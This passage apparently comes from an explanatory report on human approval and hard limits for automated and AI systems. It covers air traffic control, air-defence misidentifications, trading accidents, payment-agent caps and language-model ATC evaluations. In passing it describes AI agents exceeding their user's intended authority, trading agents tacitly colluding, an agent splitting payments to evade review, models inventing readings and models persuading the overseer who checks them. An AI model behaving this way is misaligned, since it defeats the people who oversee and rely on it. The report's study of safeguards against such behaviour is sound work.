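Three days after the nationwide extension, a network failure disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at the same time. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds made older equipment unstable. The problem affected 17 of the 22 en route centres. *FAA contractor confirms cause of nationwide ground stop* (Norman-Diamond, 2026) reports that L3Harris, which runs the network, blamed two incompatible routers and said an upgrade from copper to fibre had made the problem worse, an explanation that does not involve SMART.

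The failure is still relevant to human approval because a controller who distrusts a radar track would normally ask the pilot by radio, and this fault disrupted both radar and radio. Sources that look independent to a controller may depend on the same cable or router.

The FAA stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, about 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers and pilots used the remaining radar feeds and radio frequencies to land them safely. Stopping departures led airlines and other operators to cancel about 12,462 flights that day, but it reduced the number of aircraft that depended on unreliable equipment. Aircraft already in the air couldn't stop, so controllers and pilots still needed enough working equipment to land them.

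### Four decisions under pressure

Military and aviation history offers harder cases, in which people had to decide whether to believe a machine when lives depended on the answer.

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation for the Navy found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But the crew linked the airliner to a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport it had left, and reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

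The captain had a little under four minutes between learning of the supposed threat and deciding to fire. Better evidence was available from a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, which had the aircraft on its own radar, and from a timetable of civilian flights aboard the *Vincennes*. A crew member checked the timetable but did not find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The large Aegis display did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a smaller readout to see that the aircraft was climbing.

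On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew had one apparently independent check, an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer. The Tornado did not respond, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked its normal communications link to headquarters, where other staff might have recognised the aircraft. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

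A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot system's largely automatic operation and called for more involvement by its operators. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many more sorties than missiles, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it reports a missile. A classifier that recognised all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would produce about 41 false reports and nine true ones, so about 82% of its missile reports would be wrong. An operator who knew only that the classifier was "99.9% accurate" would probably trust those reports far too much.

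On 26 September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning satellites, which were designed to detect the heat of rocket engines.

Ground radar, a separate check, showed nothing, but it could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, several minutes into their flight. Petrov also reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. He later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. The Soviet government did not publish a full investigation, so this account relies mainly on interviews with Petrov and the recollections of a retired general.

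By contrast, disregarding an automated system led to a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude. A Swiss controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, an automatic collision-avoidance system called TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

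TCAS queries nearby transponders directly, so it did not depend on the controller's ground radar, but its commands did not appear on his screen. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that he had been covering two workstations alone while maintenance work had disabled a visual warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. The investigators also criticised unclear and inconsistent rules about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS.

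No general rule about trusting people or machines would have worked in all four cases. More trust in the machine would have helped at Überlingen, and a closer look at the Aegis data could have saved Flight 655. More doubt could have saved the Tornado, and Petrov was right to doubt his satellites. These cases became famous because something unusual happened, so we can't tell from them how often operators make the right decision. Designers can make a wrong track easier to recognise and reduce the harm if nobody recognises it in time.

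### A different kind of second sensor

As with the utility's voltage readings, a second sensor should send its data by a different route and, where possible, measure something different from the first. Missile-warning systems can combine satellites that detect heat with radar that detects the missile itself. Sunlight reflected off a cloud may cause a false detection by the satellite but won't produce a matching radar track. Two satellites of the same design would offer less protection, because the same reflection might affect both.

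A missing transponder reply may indicate an enemy, a broken device or a query sent with the wrong code, so the screen should show "no reply" rather than "hostile". When the sensors disagree, the software should show the operator both results rather than average them into one label that looks certain.

A controller may not be able to wait for a second radar sweep, and a Patriot crew under attack may not survive a one-minute wait for another sensor. The time test also applies here, so the designers should leave any check that arrives too late out of the safety argument. They should also test backup connections. On the day SMART launched, staff responding to a blown circuit in Philadelphia tried to switch to a backup line and found that a construction crew had cut it.

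### Raw data beside the recommendation

The *Vincennes* crew needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing. A small graph of its last ten altitude readings would have shown this faster than a changing number. When a model labels radar tracks, the screen could show the measured speed and altitude, the age of each reading, and the sensor that supplied it. The operator should be able to see these before the model's label, for the same reason that the utility's operators should choose a setting before seeing the recommendation.

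The designers should choose the few measurements that could contradict the recommendation and display them next to it. For SMART, these might be the latest pilot report near a storm and the number of aircraft expected in the new airspace. A warning about old weather data would also be useful. Showing every radar echo would not help much, because a controller responsible for a dozen aircraft can't inspect thousands of echoes while talking to pilots.

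Raw data help most in cases like the *Vincennes*, where good evidence exists but the crew has misunderstood it. They also make it easier to find out afterwards whether the model or the reviewer made the mistake. But they can't correct a false sensor reading, and a tired reviewer may not look at them.

### What happens when nobody answers

The system needs a default for when a reviewer is busy, disconnected or undecided. For traffic planning, the default can be to keep the existing route and schedule, as long as conventional planners still check them against the weather. If SMART stopped working, the FAA could also accept longer delays and send fewer flights into busy airspace.

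Keeping the present course is an unsafe default when two aircraft are about to collide. TCAS can give both crews coordinated commands without waiting for a controller. Because it doesn't depend on ground radar, it is a useful last layer of protection, but only if the pilots know that its commands take priority. Both aircraft in the Überlingen collision had TCAS, but there was no clear rule about priority that everyone followed.

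Air defence has no default that is safe in every case. A battery that holds fire may leave a base open to attack, while one that fires automatically may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The best choice depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby, how likely an attack is and whether the crew on the ground can take shelter. A battery could require human approval when many friendly aircraft are flying and fire automatically during a confirmed missile attack, but someone must then be responsible for changing the mode back.

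The default for nuclear weapons should be not to launch. Waiting is less dangerous for a country whose submarines or other forces could survive an attack and respond later, because its leaders don't have to treat an unconfirmed warning as their last chance to act.

### Military policy and the warning data

US policy allows automatic air defence in some circumstances. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review, including those that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle individually. In such systems, a person may be "on the loop", able to stop the system but not required to approve each shot. The Patriot cases show why the ability to stop the system offers little protection if the person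 has a minute to act and no independent information.

Nuclear policy is stricter about the final decision. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law passed the next month stated that AI must not compromise the principle that people carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, over opposition from several nuclear-armed states.

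A president with complete authority over a launch could still rely on a false warning from a model that mistook sunlight for missiles. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review addressed part of this problem by promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as those critical to carrying it out. But the officer who informs the president also needs evidence that hasn't passed through the model that produced the warning.

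Missile defence could make human approval harder to require. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. One of its aims is to destroy missiles soon after launch, while their engines are still burning. A long-range missile's engines burn for about three to five minutes, and the system must detect the launch and reach the missile within that time. If each interception required approval, the reviewer might have only seconds, so officials would need to decide in advance when the system may act on its own. They should also keep its output separate from the evidence for a nuclear response, because an automatic interception doesn't prove that the missile was real.

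## Models connected to trading and payments

A wrong payment can do harm within seconds of the model sending the order, unlike a false radar track, which does harm only after somebody acts on it. A narrow interface also protects less here than on the utility's feeder, because a short message can move a very large sum.

### What a short message can move

Suppose the utility's accounts office uses an AI agent to pay contractors' bills. Each order names one of 1,000 approved contractors and an amount of up to $500, specified to the cent. There are 50 million possible orders, so each carries at most about 26 bits. Each extra bit in the amount doubles the largest payment an order can make, so raising the limit to $5 million would add only about 13 bits per order but make the agent's worst mistake 10,000 times as large.

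The safety of this connection depends on the value of each message (h in the bound on harm, r × T × h), the number of messages per second (r) and whether anyone can reverse the transaction. Noticing a mistake afterwards helps only if someone can reverse it. A cardholder can dispute a purchase weeks later and often gets the money back. An instant bank transfer in the euro area must arrive within 10 seconds, and the sender usually can't recover it unless the recipient cooperates. A share trade binds both sides once the exchange matches their orders, though exchanges sometimes cancel trades at obviously wrong prices.

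For an instant transfer, the time to harm is therefore about 10 seconds, too short for a person to notice, understand and stop a mistake. A person has to approve the payment beforehand, or the utility has to rely on limits. Three market accidents, caused by conventional software and a typing mistake, show how such limits fail. A faulty AI model could send the same orders.

### Knight Capital: small orders at high speed

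On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had installed new code in the preceding days on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code marked orders with a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, so marked orders that reached the eighth server switched it on again.

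- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not generally read these messages, and nobody acted on them.
- At 9:30 the market opened, and orders with the marker activated the old function on the eighth server. It no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders.
- While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old function then started running on those too.
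- By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

The average trade was for about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115. A reviewer would have seen nothing unusual in any single trade, and a limit on order size would not have blocked any of them. The harm came from the speed of trading, which averaged about 1,500 trades a second.

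Knight had limits, but they were in the wrong place or had no effect. Most of its checks for mistaken orders ran before orders reached the routing software, where the fault was. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about one second, but passing it didn't stop any orders. Knight's main monitoring screen showed the positions but not the limits, and it raised no alarms. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

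### The flash crash: a rule that ignored the price

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A mutual fund company wanted to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), 75,000 in all. It used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

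| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program began selling |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and began to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
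| 3:08 | The E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop |

The program sold a fixed 9% of trading volume, a rule that assumes the market can absorb more sales when volume is high. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves, as they did that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute reached nearly eight times its earlier level. At that volume, the program would sell nearly eight times as fast, even if few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. It finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. A similar sale within the previous 12 months had taken more than five hours, according to the official report.

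The program was not the only cause. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by trading ahead of slower participants, but did not start it. US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to related charges in 2016.

The fund company intended the sale, so asking someone to confirm the amount would not have helped. The selling rule was reasonable in a calm market but dangerous when prices were falling, just as setting 16 is right for the feeder on a hot afternoon but wrong at night. A minimum price would have made the program stop selling.

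### Citigroup: $58 million becomes $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank a total of £61.6 million, and each published its findings in a *Final Notice* (2024).

At 08:54, the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700. Another field should have shown the order's true value, but the price feed behind it was down. The software used a price of minus 1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader, who was expecting to see 58 million, continued.

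At 08:56, a window listed 711 messages and showed 18 at a time. Of the 711, 65 reported hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override, and the other 646 were warnings. The trader overrode all the warnings without scrolling down. A final window then showed the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The bank's software began selling the shares in small portions scheduled over the rest of the day.

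The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 on a separate risk system, which showed the desk's exposure with the wrong sign and growing quickly. The trader cancelled the rest of the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

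### Blocks and warnings compared

The figures in the two notices show what each safeguard achieved:

| Safeguard | Relied on a person? | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on orders for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares | No | $248 billion |
| 646 warnings | Yes | None |
| Final confirmation window | Yes | None |
| Rejections on entry to the trading system, for missing data or closed markets | No | $7 billion |
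| Automatic suspensions during the sale | No | $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Yes | None |
| The trader's check of the risk system | Yes | The remaining $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the mistaken order, but the $24.6 billion still available for sale was more than 420 times what the trader had meant to sell. The bank's New York desk had a hard block that cancelled any basket of shares above a total value of $4 billion at the time. The FCA found that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the incident and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

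The hard blocks also cancelled only the 58 stock orders that broke a limit and let the other 291 continue. When one mistake affects a whole basket, the orders just under the limit are probably wrong too. Holding the entire basket until someone re-enters it would be safer.

Turning every warning into a block would stop legitimate orders. The warnings started at $50 million for one stock and $100 million for a basket, and a desk that serves large institutions sometimes has good reason to exceed those amounts. A firm can block orders it would never want to send and warn traders about unusual ones, but the warnings need to be few and specific. One line comparing the order's total with the trader's usual orders would have been more useful than 711 messages.

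However, that line would have needed a working price feed. The bank had a warning about the basket's total value, but without prices it showed only that the total could not be found. One missing feed therefore disabled both the warning and the field the trader relied on, a common cause failure. A safer design would reject any order whose value the software can't calculate.

The monitoring teams were no more effective than the warnings. The usual team had handed over to another desk at 08:48 because of planned leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and passed none on while answering clients' questions about why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

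The trader had time to correct the mistake only because the software was selling on a slow schedule, which acted as a rate limit. An AI agent that could choose to sell everything at once would remove that protection without exceeding any limit on order size.

### Limits before the order leaves

The first limits on an order are those set by the firm that sends it. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 has required such limits since 2011 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm above a preset credit or capital limit, orders with a wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule covers individual orders and also orders sent over a short period, taken together, which matters when each order is as small as Knight's were.

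These limits work without a human, but only if they are connected to the software that sends the orders. Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certification under this rule in March 2012, less than five months before the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). An AI trading agent needs the same check at the last point before the exchange, so that no software can create new orders after the check.

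The thresholds also need regular review. Citigroup's system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. The bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the 2022 accident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken order.

### Kill switches and testing

RTS 6, which contains the EU's main rules for firms that trade by algorithm, has applied since January 2018. It requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders, and an automatic throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated person turns it back on. Such a throttle could have stopped Knight's software within seconds.

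Someone usually has to decide to use a kill switch, and that decision can be slow. Knight's staff left the system connected while they looked for the cause, and the firm had no written procedure for when to disconnect. Firms can avoid this delay by setting the conditions in advance and having simple software trigger the switch. But cancelling open orders doesn't undo completed trades. If a firm has bought shares but not yet sold the contracts meant to offset them, stopping could leave it with more risk than before. The fallback should therefore include someone with the authority and skill to close the remaining positions.

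RTS 6 also requires firms to test algorithms away from live markets and to check each year that their systems can handle twice their recent peak message volume. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds, but someone still has to respond to them. The UK has similar requirements. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time without following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have revealed that an order without a known value could enter the systems and reach the exchange.

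### Market-wide halts

Exchanges can stop trading for everyone. In the United States, before 3:25 p.m., share trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Individual stocks also have price bands around their recent average price. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

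These halts are automatic, as was the five-second pause in 2010. No trader could have studied the market in five seconds, but the pause interrupted the selling and gave buyers a chance to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction to set a new price. But the 2010 pause covered only one exchange's futures, and many individual shares kept falling after it. CME Group (2010), which runs that exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits across related markets.

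Today's 7% threshold for a market-wide halt would have stopped share trading during the flash crash, when the S&P 500 fell by as much as 8.6%. It would not have helped Knight, which moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% without causing a general collapse. A single firm can lose all its money before the market falls far enough to trigger a halt.

### How firms use AI agents now

Firms have been cautious about letting AI agents trade. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026). In shopping and payments, she said, agents mostly made recommendations and people carried out the transactions, but technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the transactions too.

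Some payment systems for AI agents limit the purchases an agent can make. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, a customer who is present for the purchase signs the exact basket and price. A customer who is not present signs instructions in advance, which can include a maximum price and an expiry time. In the same month, OpenAI and Stripe published a system that gives the merchant a payment token. The token works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

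A token like this is a hard limit if the payment company enforces it, because an agent can't persuade the company to accept a larger sum. A signature is weaker evidence of safety, because it proves that the customer authorised a payment but not that they read the details or that the agent chose an honest seller. Customers who confirm dozens of small purchases may also stop checking them, like the reviewers with approval fatigue.

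Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that agents may need more sophisticated governance. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and restrict what they can do. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in October 2025 that authorities were at an early stage in monitoring AI use. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

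None of these bodies has set a standard spending limit for agents, so a company that uses one has to choose its own.

### A payment agent with a daily cap

The utility's agent can pay up to $500 at a time and send 200 payments an hour. If a fault or a false invoice makes every payment wrong, the utility can lose $100,000 in an hour. It could reduce this by slowing the agent down or by capping the total it can spend in a day:

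| Arrangement | Most it can lose in one hour | Most it can lose from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment, 200 payments an hour | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| The same limit, 100 payments an hour | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| 200 payments an hour with a $5,000 daily cap | $5,000 | $5,000, or $10,000 if the cap resets at midnight |

Halving the message rate halves the loss, but the loss still grows until somebody notices. With the cap, the agent has to stop after ten payments of $500, which takes three minutes at full speed. The loss that day no longer depends on T, the time until somebody notices, which the utility knows least about. The cap should cover any 24-hour period, so that the agent can't reach it just before midnight and start again just after.

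If the average bill is $40, the daily spending cap allows 125 payments. A limit of ten payments a day would give the utility the same protection but make the agent nearly useless for small bills. However, a fault at nine in the morning could use up the spending allowance and delay every genuine payment for the rest of the day, and an attacker might cause this on purpose. The accounts office needs a manual way to make urgent payments, and someone should find out why the agent reached the cap before raising it.

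The bank should enforce the cap, because anyone who took over the agent's computer could change a limit stored there. The cap should count payments that the agent has ordered but the bank has not yet completed. Knight's position limits left out its outstanding orders, so they understated how much the firm had committed. The cap should also cover all the utility's agents together, since 20 agents with separate caps of $5,000 a day could still lose $100,000 in a day.

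Human approval is more useful once these limits are in place. At 200 payments an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds for each one, which is barely enough to open an invoice. The utility could let the agent pay known contractors within the cap, while a person reviews new contractors, changed bank details and larger bills. The software should add up payments to the same contractor. Otherwise, the agent could avoid review by splitting a $5,000 bill into ten smaller payments.

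### When many models react alike

A firm's limits apply only to its own orders. Suppose 200 investment firms use models from the same supplier, and bad news leads each model to recommend selling $20 million of shares. Each firm's reviewer sees a modest sale with a sensible reason, cannot see the other 199 orders, and approves it. Together the firms sell $4 billion, about as much as the program that helped to start the flash crash, even though no reviewer made an obvious mistake.

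The utility's 200 feeders had a similar problem, but one company ran them all and could study them together. Competing investment firms don't show each other their orders. Even if a reviewer at one firm suspected that all the others were about to sell, that firm's safest choice might be to sell first.

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI in financial markets over the past year. In an April letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, it said the risks from advanced AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Insurance Journal, 2026). It rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it would test for herding that could amplify a sell-off. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The Bank warned that these agents could amplify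 volatility and shortages of ready cash or buyers, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, also raised the possibility of collusion. For example, trading agents might learn to avoid undercutting each other without exchanging messages.

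The experimental evidence is mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in simulated markets gave more weight than people to an asset's underlying value, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Language models can also be less prone than people to copying other traders, though instructions to maximise profit can make them do so. These results suggest that AI could make some kinds of panic less likely.

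But models can act alike without copying each other. In the same experiments, the models' strategies varied less than people's. If many firms' models value a share in nearly the same way, the same mistake or piece of news could make them all sell at once. Trading simulations can't yet show how likely this is in real markets, where firms give their models different data, instructions and limits.

In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate a market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The researchers plan to compare the agents with simpler rule-based traders, look for what makes the agents' decisions similar, and test ways to change their behaviour under stress. The project was still under way as of June 2026.

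Breeden has suggested that regulators may need a market-wide kill switch or circuit breaker for faulty AI models. Falling prices trigger existing trading halts, so regulators don't have to know which models caused the fall, but the halts begin only after some damage is done. A switch aimed at particular models could work sooner if regulators knew which firms used them. It could also remove many buyers when buyers were most needed, so regulators would have to test what happens to prices when all those models stop trading at once.

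## Models that speak and listen

A bank's software can check the amount on a payment order before any money moves because the order has fixed fields. Speech has no such fields, so a model that talks to people can say anything its language allows, and its words take effect when somebody believes them.

Suppose the utility adds a language model to its voltage adviser. The model phones the operator to explain unusual recommendations, and answers calls from repair crews who want a feeder's voltage changed or its power switched off. The operator still makes every change.

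### What a five-minute call carries

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* describes the method. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information per syllable. A syllable carries less information when the one before it makes it easy to guess. The average ranged from 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, but people spoke the denser languages more slowly, so the rates were nearly equal.

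At 39 bits a second, a five-minute call carries about 11,700 bits, as much as ten days of the utility's voltage settings. Counting words instead of sounds would give about 3,900. A standard digital telephone line carries far more, at 64,000 bits every second. Much of the extra data is the sound of the voice, including accent, tone and hesitations, which listeners use to judge who is speaking and how sure they are.

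The engineers can't list every sentence the model might say on the phone. The calls also go to the operator, who is supposed to be the check on the model. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Freestone defines communication as an attempt to control someone's behaviour without direct force. By that definition, a spoken explanation of setting 12 is an attempt to influence the operator's decision.

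### Turning sound into an instruction

In many listening systems, a speech recogniser turns sound into text and a language model then interprets the text. The usual measure of the recogniser is its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person spoke.

*ATCCaps* (2026) reports that a recogniser tuned to air traffic speech had word error rates of about 15% and 20% on two sets of recordings. If each word had an independent 15% chance of error, only about one in five ten-word instructions would be transcribed without error. Real errors tend to cluster in noisy transmissions, so the true share is probably higher. But many of the remaining errors involved long call signs and place names, which identify the aircraft and where it should go.

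The word error rate counts a missed "good morning" as two errors and a wrong runway number as one. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a system for testing AI assistance in aviation, points out that this measure doesn't show how errors affect pilots and controllers in critical events.

In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) tried to weight errors by their consequences. They gave 11 language models written transcripts of 1,000 radio transmissions from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to identify the action, such as taxiing or giving way, and details such as the call sign and runway. Five licensed controllers from Beijing had rated how much each kind of detail mattered to safety. A call sign got a weight of 1.00, a runway 0.95 and a greeting 0.05.

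The scoring worked like this:

1. For each transmission, the model earned the weighted share of the critical details that it got right.
2. If it named the wrong action, it lost the whole score for a high-risk action, 60% for a medium-risk one and 20% for a low-risk one.
3. The final score was the average over all transmissions, with 1 as a perfect result.

The best model scored 0.69, but the best score was only 0.42 under a stricter rule that gave no credit for a transmission with any critical error. The leading models usually identified call signs correctly, often more than 94% of the time. Models from different families had difficulty with runways, and several identified fewer than 20% of them correctly. A ground vehicle or aircraft that receives the wrong runway number could drive into the path of a landing aircraft.

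Results were much worse with real audio. Chang and colleagues used five speech recognisers to transcribe the recordings and passed the text to GPT-4o-mini. Its score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to between 0.01 and 0.07, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to 0.00.

These scores do not measure how often errors would cause accidents. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to give way to a fuel truck, and the model gets everything right except the vehicle. With a weight of 1.00 for the call sign and 0.65 for the vehicle, the model still scores about 0.61, even though the pilot may wait for the wrong vehicle and hit the truck. The runway results are also based on only 68 mentions of a runway.

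The audio test used a small, older model and general-purpose recognisers, so better ones would probably score higher. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring, which required a close match and could reject a correct call sign that the recogniser had written in another form. Even so, the utility shouldn't rely on a test with typed transcripts if its crews will call from a windy roadside.

### Sounding right and being right

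Giving instructions is a different task from understanding them. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a sightseeing flight over San Francisco Bay. They gave each model the pilot's 36 recorded transmissions one at a time and compared its replies with the real controller's.

The main measure of similarity, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both replies, though not necessarily side by side. Scores range from 0 for replies with no words in common to 1 for identical replies. The best result was 0.31, from a model given a sample conversation from another flight and the real controller's earlier replies. The same model scored 0.275 when it had to build on its own earlier replies, as it would in use.

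A score of 0.31 doesn't mean that 31% of the instructions were correct. A controller can word the same instruction in several ways, so a correct reply may score poorly. A reply with a dangerous error may still score well, because "contact tower on 120.3" differs from "contact tower on 120.2" by a single digit.

Ghazanfari and colleagues therefore also had another language model grade a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. On average, the replies scored about 4.1 for their handling of call signs and for brevity, but 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who regraded 180 of them gave an average of 3.8 for correctness, compared with the model's 2.9, but also scored correctness lowest. The expert could see the model's grades, which may have made the two sets of scores more alike.

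More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. When the models had a sample conversation to follow, average similarity was 0.244 with the simplest prompt and 0.159 with the most detailed one. Under the detailed prompt, models often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" made another more likely. Showing the models the real controller's earlier replies largely fixed this, but it also led them to invent wind and air-pressure readings like those the controller had given.

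The test covered one flight, and its scripted pilot couldn't question a bad instruction. The models also had no radar or live weather data, so no prompt could have given them all the information they needed. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them for drafting routine messages, supporting training or screening recordings. Newer models may do better, but they would still need radar and live weather data.

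A model can sound fluent and still be wrong, which makes human approval harder because people tend to check a fluent speaker less carefully. If a utility's model says "feeder seven steady at one one eight volts" in perfect control-room language, the operator can't tell by listening whether the number came from the sensor or was made up.

### Persuading the person who checks

A model could also persuade an operator to accept a setting they would otherwise reject. The best evidence on AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026). It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

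In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Other participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, to show how much ratings would change without a discussion of the policy.

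| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

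In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

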